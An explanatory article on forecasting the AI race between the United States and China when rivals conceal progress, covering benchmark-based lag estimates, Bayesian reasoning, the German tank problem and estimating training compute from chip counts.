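# Forecasting an AI Race When Rivals' Progress Is Hidden

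## What must be forecast and what a rival can hide

An AI race is a competition between companies or governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence, or to put it to use first. Forecasting such a race means estimating where each competitor stands today and where it will stand later. The main difficulty, as in the military and economic assessments that states have long made of one another, is that competitors publish some of what they do and conceal the rest. The best-known AI race is between the United States and China. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. Outsiders can usually test only the public frontier, meaning the most capable models that have been released.

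A government considering export controls, or a company considering a delay, has to act on a belief about whether its rival is behind, level or ahead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced such a decision in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Developers can achieve both aims only if their lead over such states is long enough that they can give up some of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Amodei as holding that the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees.

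The same dependence appears in a formal commitment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July 2026 version as current on December 2. An appendix covers the case where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic promises that it will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether this case applies.

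Mistakes in either direction are harmful. A company that overestimates its rival may skip safety work to win a race it is already winning. If it underestimates its rival, it may fall behind because it thinks it has a lead. Headlines are little help in judging the gap. In autumn 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of about 3 percent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

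### What "the outcome of the race" can mean

In July 2025 the Trump administration released an AI action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticizes the premise that the contest has one finish line and one victor. This matters for forecasting because a country can lead under one definition of the outcome and trail under another.

The most common definition is being first to a stated capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, AGI means systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Even a narrower threshold is hard to define. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research after people asked whether it would count as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed constant for other reasons. The company decided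 that it would not, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Winning the race can also be defined as having the most widely used AI. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the US government is betting that frontier capability will turn into lasting strategic advantage, while the Chinese government is betting that adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems will count for more. But "most widely used" is ambiguous, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that measures of digital capability imply contradictory theories of what diffusion is. Three American companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, but Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Forecasters will therefore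 name different leaders depending on whether they count cloud capacity or downloads.

The outcome can also mean military advantage. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* treats integrating AI into national security organizations as a separate race from innovation, so a country could build the best model and still be slow to use it. Some strategists expect that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival could overcome. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counters that competitors will replicate AGI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Although this comparison shows that a lead can be temporary, a four-year monopoly could still be valuable.

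A usable forecast has to name an outcome, a date and a test. "China will win" is too vague to turn out false. A more precise forecast would be "By the end of 2027 a Chinese developer will have trained a model, released or not, that scores at least 80 percent on a named test." Outsiders may never learn whether that forecast was right, because it covers unreleased models.

### What a rival can hide

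JPMorganChase points out that neither government, nor the companies working under it, has much incentive to disclose progress or constraints. Strengths and weaknesses therefore usually stay hidden until some event reveals them. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that the gap was much narrower than many analysts had assumed.

The most obvious thing a rival can hide is a model it has trained, and may use internally, but has not released. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Anthropic's scaling policy gives outsiders a partial view of its internal models. If the company determines that one poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis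 of those risks within 30 days. A rival with no such rule can withhold that information.

Outsiders have to infer what computing power, or compute, Chinese developers use to train and run their models. Brookings says only that DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched leading American systems "despite likely having access to far less compute". JPMorganChase relies on reports that DeepSeek trained its later V4 model on Huawei chips.

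Spending looks more open because companies announce budgets, but the announced totals do not show what any company spent on training a particular model. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of about $160 billion for each American company.

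Companies guard their methods too. Anthropic reserves the right to redact technical details of its models and training from its public risk reports, and outside reviewers who see the full text must not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. It is also unclear how much rivals rely on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Brookings judges that this explains only part of their performance, since they also publish reports of genuine innovations. The extent of distillation matters greatly to a forecaster because a follower that relies on it will slow down if the leader stops releasing models, while one that relies on its own methods may not.

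Finally, a competitor can hide its plans for training and deployment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Rivals know about both changes because Amodei chose to announce them. Without the announcement, an outsider relying on the old schedule would have been wrong by six weeks or more.

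Concealment harms forecasts more when the competitors are close. Bick and Potter (2026) observe in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that relative capability becomes harder to assess as rivals converge. An estimate that may be off by three months either way is enough to tell who leads when the gap is 12 months, but not when it is two.

### Secrets and mysteries

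Better spying would fill only some of these gaps. Joseph Nye, in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), explained why to a US commission on intelligence by distinguishing secrets from mysteries. A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. Spying can't resolve a mystery, such as whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, because the people being spied on don't know the answer either. *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), a RAND study by Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard, makes the same distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a puzzle, because the information that would settle it existed. Mysteries concern future events that depend on other events, so no information can settle them now.

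Each of the things that an AI developer can hide has both a secret part and a mysterious part:

| Subject | Secret: the answer exists | Mystery: nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld models | Test results of a finished model | Abilities of a model still to be trained |
| Compute | Chips installed today | Chips available after the next change in export rules |
| Spending | Money spent last quarter | Whether investors will pay for the next expansion |
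| Methods | The training procedure in use | Whether that procedure works at ten times the scale |
| Deployment | The plan as it now stands | What leaders will do if a rival moves first |

A spy who copied every file in the rival's offices could fill in the middle column but would still have to guess at the right-hand one. The UK's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, quoted in geopolitic.ro (2024), describes this as the "inability to transform a mystery into a secret". The review treats an enemy's intentions as knowable, but what a leader truly believes as a mystery. On this view, a written plan to give AI control of some weapons would be a secret, while the leader's willingness to carry it out in a crisis would be a mystery.

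Mysteries can also upset a projection that starts from accurate knowledge of a rival's secrets. Nye recalled that one could estimate that Iran would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon from its own resources, but that the breakup of the Soviet Union might put material and experts on the black market and shorten that time sharply. More recently, the United States relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, and Beijing then limited imports to favor its domestic chip industry. A forecaster could not have predicted either decision from an exact count of the chips already in Chinese data centers.

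A model's final abilities must be forecast while it is in training, because even its developer does not know them yet. Once training ends, those abilities exist and the developer can hide them. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, advises analysts to tell policymakers openly how little forecasting can provide. For a hidden AI program, that includes saying which parts of an estimate more intelligence gathering could improve.

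### Putting numbers on a hidden rival

Forecasters have a small set of tools for turning incomplete evidence into a probability. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the follower has secretly drawn level with the leader. A forecaster might begin with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If a follower secretly drew level in 4 of 20 such cases, the base rate is 20 percent, and the odds are 4 to 16, or 1 to 4.

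Next comes evidence. An indicator is something observable that is more likely under one hypothesis about a rival than under another. Say that the rival's researchers stop publishing on training methods, and that the forecaster expects this 60 percent of the time if the rival has drawn level and 20 percent of the time if it has not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, here 3. Bayes' rule in odds form then reads:

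new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1/4 × 3, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, about 43 percent. Suppose the rival is also caught distilling the leader's models on a large scale, and that this is half as likely if it has drawn level as if it has not. The odds fall to 3 to 8, or about 27 percent. The forecaster can multiply the ratios this way only if they take the first indicator into account when judging the second ratio. If one government order caused two changes in behavior, treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice.

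Silence is usually weak evidence. If a rival would say nothing 95 percent of the time when level and 90 percent of the time when behind, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and silence raises the probability that the rival is level from 20 percent to 21. The starting probability can matter more than the evidence. For a forecaster whose reference class gives 50 percent instead of 20, the same halt in publications raises the probability to 75 percent instead of 43.

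A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance occur. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose three of ten questions turn out "yes". One forecaster says 30 percent for every question. Another says 60 percent for five of them, including the three that turn out "yes", and 0 percent for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second shows which events are more likely.

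The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent to every question gives 0.25. The first forecaster above scores 0.21 and the second 0.12. The score can be calculated only once the answers are known, which happens soon for forecasts about released models but may take years for forecasts about withheld ones.

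### Risk and deep uncertainty

All of this arithmetic needs starting numbers, which a casino has. It does not know where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the probabilities. Decision theorists call this situation risk. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.

Analysts of a hidden AI race can disagree on all of these. They differ over whether compute or efficient methods will drive progress, which is a dispute about the model. They choose different reference classes, which give them different starting probabilities. Those who care about the frontier value outcomes differently from those who care about adoption. The likelihood ratios are often guesses as well. In the example of the halted publications, if the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the probability could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent.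 Reporting only the middle of that range would hide the disagreement from the person who has to decide.

JPMorganChase describes a shift of this kind in American policy. The Biden administration put more weight on restricting China because it assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China achieved it first. Under Trump, the bank says, policy no longer rests on a single governing assumption and has become more "all-weather", meaning that it can accommodate several scenarios.

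### Five approaches and where they part

Analysts have five main ways of reasoning about a rival whose progress is hidden. They can measure the models it has released and treat the results as a guide to its position. They can count its inputs (chips, electricity, money and researchers) and infer what it is able to build. If they distrust both kinds of evidence, they can give most weight to what the rival withholds, because they believe its best work is hidden. They can start from how past rivalries, and past estimates of rivals, turned out. If they doubt any single forecast, they can look for a robust choice, which is an action that does acceptably well across many possible situations.

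They differ on three questions. The first is what the rival intends, since chip counts are a poor guide to a competitor that is aiming at cheap, widely used models rather than AGI. The second is how far anyone can trust the rival's signals, since an announced delay or a boastful release may be meant for competitors to see. The third is how much precision the evidence allows: a lag in months, a rough probability, or only a list of possibilities to prepare for.

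## Estimating the gap from released models

Released models are the one part of a rival's work that outsiders can examine directly. Anyone can test a released model, and others can repeat the test and compare results. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the developer can't quietly substitute a different version for the test.

The main argument for estimating the gap from released models is that outsiders can check the estimate by testing the models, which they can't do with a guess about a secret budget. Tests show what a rival has built, while chips and budgets show only what it might be able to build. Thousands of people can run a released model, so false claims about it don't last long. Disagreements can also be traced to their causes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model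 in April 2026 and got a less flattering result than DeepSeek had. CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm it was running the model correctly, and it listed its results test by test, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

To estimate the gap from test results, an analyst has to combine many tests into one score and then convert the difference in scores into time. The choices made in these steps can change the estimate by months.

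### From test results to one score

CAISI combines its tests with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version, which works like this:

1. Each model has an unknown capability, θ, and each question has an unknown difficulty, δ.
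2. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If capability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. If capability is higher by 1, p is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, p is 88 percent.
3. The tester records which models solved which questions. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results. Questions that few models solve get a high δ.
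4. The tester converts each θ to a more convenient scale. Only differences between scores have a meaning, because adding the same number to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The formula also makes two models easy to compare. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same question cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their capabilities.

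In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task. The gap is 460 points, or 2.3 times 200, so GPT-5.5 has 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5 times the odds. The ratio of the models' success rates is smaller and depends on the task. When DeepSeek's model has a 10 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about 58 percent; at 50 percent, GPT-5.5 has about 93 percent, and at 90 percent, about 99 percent. The gap therefore adds most to the chance of success on tasks that DeepSeek's model usually fails.

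The model treats this ratio as the same for every task, which is only roughly true. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both solved 96 percent of the problems from one mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of hacking challenges and DeepSeek's model solved 32 percent. A single score averages over such differences. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark, or standard test, within a domain.

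The best-known alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the same theory but works with a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its answers to single questions. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that each benchmark has two parameters. The difficulty, D, is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and the slope, α, measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability θ has an expected score of σ(α(θ − D)). A benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar ability.

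The index can also include models that have not all taken the same tests. This makes it broader than CAISI's measure but less uniform, since CAISI runs its own tests with fixed budgets. The two scales also have different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch's scale and GPT-5 scores 150, so a 10-point difference there is large.

### From scores to months

Forecasters can express a gap as time in two ways. The backward lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. Most published figures are backward lags, because those need only past data.

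Even a backward lag requires choosing a date to count from, because companies release models only every few weeks or months and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. An analyst can count from the leader's last model that scored slightly lower than the follower's, which overstates the lag, or from the first that scored slightly higher, which understates it. An analyst can also fit a trend line through the leader's scores and count from the date when the line passed the follower's score.

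DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, shows how much this matters. It scores 149.24 in the data that Epoch AI published in September, which gives three backward lags:

| Method | American point of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier model | o3-pro, 147.51, June 10, 2025 | 10.4 months |
| Nearest later model | GPT-5, 150.00, August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Fitted trend line | Line passes 149.24 in mid-July 2025 | 9.2 months |

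V4 Pro's score is uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent range runs from 147.46 to 151.23, which corresponds to lags of 10.7 and 7.6 months on the trend line. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat over- and underestimates alike and show whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the type of curve, and a smooth line can hide a sudden change of pace.

The forward lag depends on the follower's speed. Suppose the leader is G points ahead and gains b points a year, while the follower gains d. The backward lag is then G/b years and the forward lag is G/d years. If the gap is 8 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward lag is about 7 months and the forward lag is nearly 10 months. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

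In July 2026, scaling01 used trend lines to estimate China's backward lag at about six months. scaling01 also extended the Chinese line and projected that it would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched that model. The 90 percent range for this gap was 8.7 to 14.4 months. That range reflects only the uncertainty of the fitted line, so a change in export rules or a new training method could put the true gap outside it.

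### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

The rule for deciding when two models are level can matter as much as the scores. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch reported as four months. But Epoch later estimated the trend at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months.

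Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

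The remaining month has less to do with uncertainty. Epoch counts back to the last day on which the closed frontier was not better than the open model, which is the day before a better closed model came out. The method therefore resembles counting from the nearest later model, which gives the shortest lag. The 14 points a year is also an average since September 2024, and actual progress came in steps. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

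Four months is best read as a low estimate, the shortest lag consistent with the test results. A central estimate would be six or seven months. A government that fears being overtaken might still plan around four, as long as it knows that the estimate is low.

Comparing open models with closed ones is also not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because some strong Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. That analysis used yet another rule, under which two models are level if they are within one point of each other.

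### What the figures for DeepSeek V4 measure

Published estimates of V4 Pro's lag behind the frontier range from two months to more than eight. CAISI's headline estimate was eight months, because the model performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own test results as putting the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results for short tasks and for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

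| Source | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI reads them | About 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected |
| UK AISI, short tasks | 5 months | Separate hacking skills |
| UK AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | A long attack without human help |
| CAISI | About 8 months | Five domains, some tests non-public |
| Epoch AI's scores | 8.5 to 10.4 months | Many benchmarks combined |

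These figures are compatible because V4 Pro is close to the frontier on well-known tests of mathematics and science but much further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. The two-month figure is the outlier and comes from tests the developer chose. Eight months or a little more is a better estimate of how far behind the model is overall.

Stanford University's yearly AI Index seems to give a very different estimate. According to Business Today (2026), it described the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. DeepSeek released V4 a month later, so the figure describes an earlier Chinese model. It also measures something different, the gap in Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026). Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one.

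A percentage of such a score means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 37 percent on CAISI's scale but by 6 percent on Epoch's. Votes are easier to interpret. If the leader had 1,500 points on the chess-style scale that such leaderboards use, Stanford's 2.7 percent gap would be about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons. So Stanford's figure shows that people who chat with the best models barely prefer the American one. That helps forecast which models people will adopt. But both models can answer most chatbot questions well, so the American model could still be many months ahead on the hardest tasks.

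### The latest estimates

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag than CAISI had found for DeepSeek. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This does not prove that the gap shrank by two months between the spring and the summer, because CAISI had changed its tests in the meantime. It had dropped the abstract reasoning benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

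Other evidence does point to a narrower gap. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability for the open-weight models of 2026, down from six to ten months for those of early and mid-2025. Epoch's scores also show the gap narrowing. Measured against the American trend line on the day of release, the best Chinese model was 7.3 months behind in January 2026 (Kimi K2.5) and again in early April (GLM-5.1). The lag was 6.4 months in May (Qwen3.7-Max) and 5.1 in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

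However, the follower's lag is shortest on these days. A backward lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. By mid-August, when Epoch's data end, the Chinese lag was back to about six months. Headlines about a closing gap tend to appear at these low points, just after a Chinese release.

The percentages in the news have fallen faster. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily gave a figure of 3 percent and credited a wider group of Chinese developers with matching DeepSeek's advances. As with Stanford's figure, nobody can convert these percentages into months without knowing the scale and how fast the leader moves along it.

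Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its low estimate of four months to a report by Mozilla. The highest recent estimate in months is Ahmed's upper limit of nine. A backward lag of about six months fits most of the evidence from 2026, and anything from four to nine is defensible. The lag is least certain for the months since August, because the detailed scores stop there and both countries have kept releasing models.

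### Objections to the tests

Critics of these estimates first object to the choice of benchmarks. Because CAISI weights domains equally, its one hacking benchmark counts as much as its three mathematics benchmarks combined. With more weight on mathematics, DeepSeek would look almost level. CAISI answers that it committed to its tests before it saw the results. This rules out picking tests to get a desired answer, but the tests could still happen to favor the strengths of American models.

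An earlier test suggests the pattern is real. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, partly on different benchmarks. Kimi scored 93 percent on one mathematics test, against GPT-5's 92, but solved only 40 percent of a set of hacking problems, against GPT-5's 74. Chinese developers have been closest to the frontier in mathematics for some time. The size of the gap therefore depends on which capabilities the forecaster is worried about.

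Indexes don't remove this problem. The index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, uses hand-set weights, and scaling01 calculates that 58 percent of the weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch's statistical method doesn't need hand-set weights, but it still can't measure an ability that no benchmark tests.

A second worry is that developers train their models on test material. The questions and answers of a public benchmark are on the internet, so they may end up in a model's training data. A developer can also train a model on similar problems until its scores rise without much gain elsewhere. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and considers heavier tuning to public tests a plausible reason. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects the same of Kimi K3 and calls the practice "benchmaxxing".

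The results for software engineering fit this suspicion. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark made from real programming problems, Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent, GLM-5.2 75 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 and GLM-5.2 42. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. The wider gap on PortBench doesn't prove that the Chinese models were trained on the public test, because PortBench tests a different skill. It involves rewriting whole programs in another language rather than fixing reported faults, and the Chinese models may simply be worse at that.

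If CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private, nobody else can repeat the test, and repeatability was the main reason to trust released models as evidence. The best remedy is for several testers to keep separate private tests and compare results. CAISI and UK AISI already do this to some extent for hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks.

Testers may also underestimate a model because of weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example through better instructions, software tools or more time. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests in July and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI says it made no special effort to optimize open-weight models and has probably underestimated them slightly.

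To guard against this, CAISI uses the settings that developers recommend, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one benchmark and Z.ai's on two. The error probably still makes Chinese models look further behind than they are, particularly on long tasks, where a good setup matters most. For the July evaluation, CAISI also ran the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so their scores are close to a maximum, while the Chinese scores may not be.

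A more basic objection is that accuracy scores leave out the cost of each answer. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's model cost $0.28.

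The advantage is smaller against a cheaper American model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has a similar overall score, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Advertised prices may also differ from the actual cost of running a model. A low cost makes it easier to run a model many times, and seventy independent attempts at a task with a 5 percent chance of success will almost certainly produce at least one success. But repetition doesn't help with a task the model cannot do. Cost therefore matters a great deal for adoption and misuse, but much less for who reaches a new capability first.

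Finally, the tester may have an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek had "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and objected that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one.

The objection is a fair warning, but CAISI's estimates are no harsher than independent ones. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Epoch's scores imply at least 8.5. For GLM-5.2, CAISI estimated six months, and Epoch's scores imply about seven to eight. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, which would be an unexpected statement from an agency bent on belittling Chinese work. The critics have a better case on the direction of the gap, since the evidence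 from the first half of 2026 points to a narrowing. The Chinese developers have at least as strong an interest in the result as CAISI, and their figures differ more from the independent ones than CAISI's do.

### What released models leave out

All of these tests compare public frontiers. The lag between public frontiers equals the real lag only if both sides wait equally long before releasing a finished model. Suppose the public lag is six months, the leader holds its models back for three months and the follower for one. The real lag is then eight months, which is the public lag plus the two extra months the leader waited. If the follower holds its models back for longer, the real lag is shorter than the public one. According to scaling01, one such delay occurred at Anthropic, where staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it.

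A test also can't show how a model gained its abilities. Two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of compute, and one may have gained much of its score through distillation. A good result shows the minimum a rival can do, but the rival may have stronger models that it hasn't released. A rival that has released nothing for six months may have stalled or may be withholding its best work.

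## Estimating progress from chips, power, money and people

A rival's long silence is easier to interpret if outsiders can see what it is building. A developer preparing a much larger model probably has to double its computing power, while a stalled one has little reason to. Many analysts therefore start with the chips, power, money and people that go into a developer's models.

The case for this approach is that large inputs are hard to hide and come before results. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and the buildings that house them need large power supplies and cooling systems. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing land for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Anyone with satellite images could have seen this computing power coming 20 months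 before any model could use it.

### Counting German tanks

Inferring a rival's strength from physical traces has a famous precedent. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to estimate German arms production from markings on captured equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) describe the method in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* and compare its estimates with German records that became available after the war.

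The textbook version assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that every tank is equally likely to fall into enemy hands. If an army captures k tanks and the highest serial number among them is m, the estimate of the total is:

N = m + m/k − 1

Suppose four captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. Germany must have built at least 60. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps that average 14 numbers each. If a gap of the same size separates number 60 from the last tank built, the total is 74. The formula also gives 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. With only four tanks, the 95 percent range is wide, from 60 to about 127. With 20 tanks, the upper limit would be only 16 percent above the highest number seen.

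Real tanks were harder to count. The Germans gave each model its own blocks of 100 numbers and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts noticed that the numbers in their sample clustered in the lower part of the blocks, and corrected for it. They also checked the totals against serial numbers on engines and gearboxes. The table shows tanks produced per month:

| Month | Actual output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate |
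|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The worst serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high, while the best conventional one was more than four times too high. Conventional analysts had contradictory reports from agents and prisoners, which could support almost any figure, so they chose figures that seemed reasonable. German factories stamped serial numbers for purposes such as tracing faults and ordering spare parts, not to mislead an enemy.

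The analysts' estimates were sometimes far off. They counted components of the V-1 flying bomb and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably finished no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. The analysts also underestimated assault gun production by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943, because collectors in the field had neglected to record the guns' markings. Estimates of AI chips can go wrong in the same two ways, by counting a part that is not the bottleneck or by missing a whole source of supply.

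### From chips to training compute

The amount of computation behind a model is a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Speed here means the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum that goes into useful calculations. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

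Horinger can serve as an example. Epoch AI estimates that in August 2026 the chips there could together perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, which covers the first two terms. For the other two, Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, offers some guidance. Huawei reported a utilization of about 30 percent for a well-tuned training run on roughly 6,000 of its chips, and Cunningham assumes that crashes and restarts leave 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time productive. If Huawei devoted the whole site to one training run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and 60 percent of that time was productive, the run would use:

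1.6 × 10^20 × 0.30 × (0.60 × 7.8 million) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

That speed applies to 8-bit arithmetic, and training in more precise 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the result. Cunningham estimates that the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A single known site could therefore produce a hidden model with roughly five to nine times as much training compute as one of the best Chinese models yet released. This is an upper limit, because outsiders don't know how much of Horinger is used to train models.

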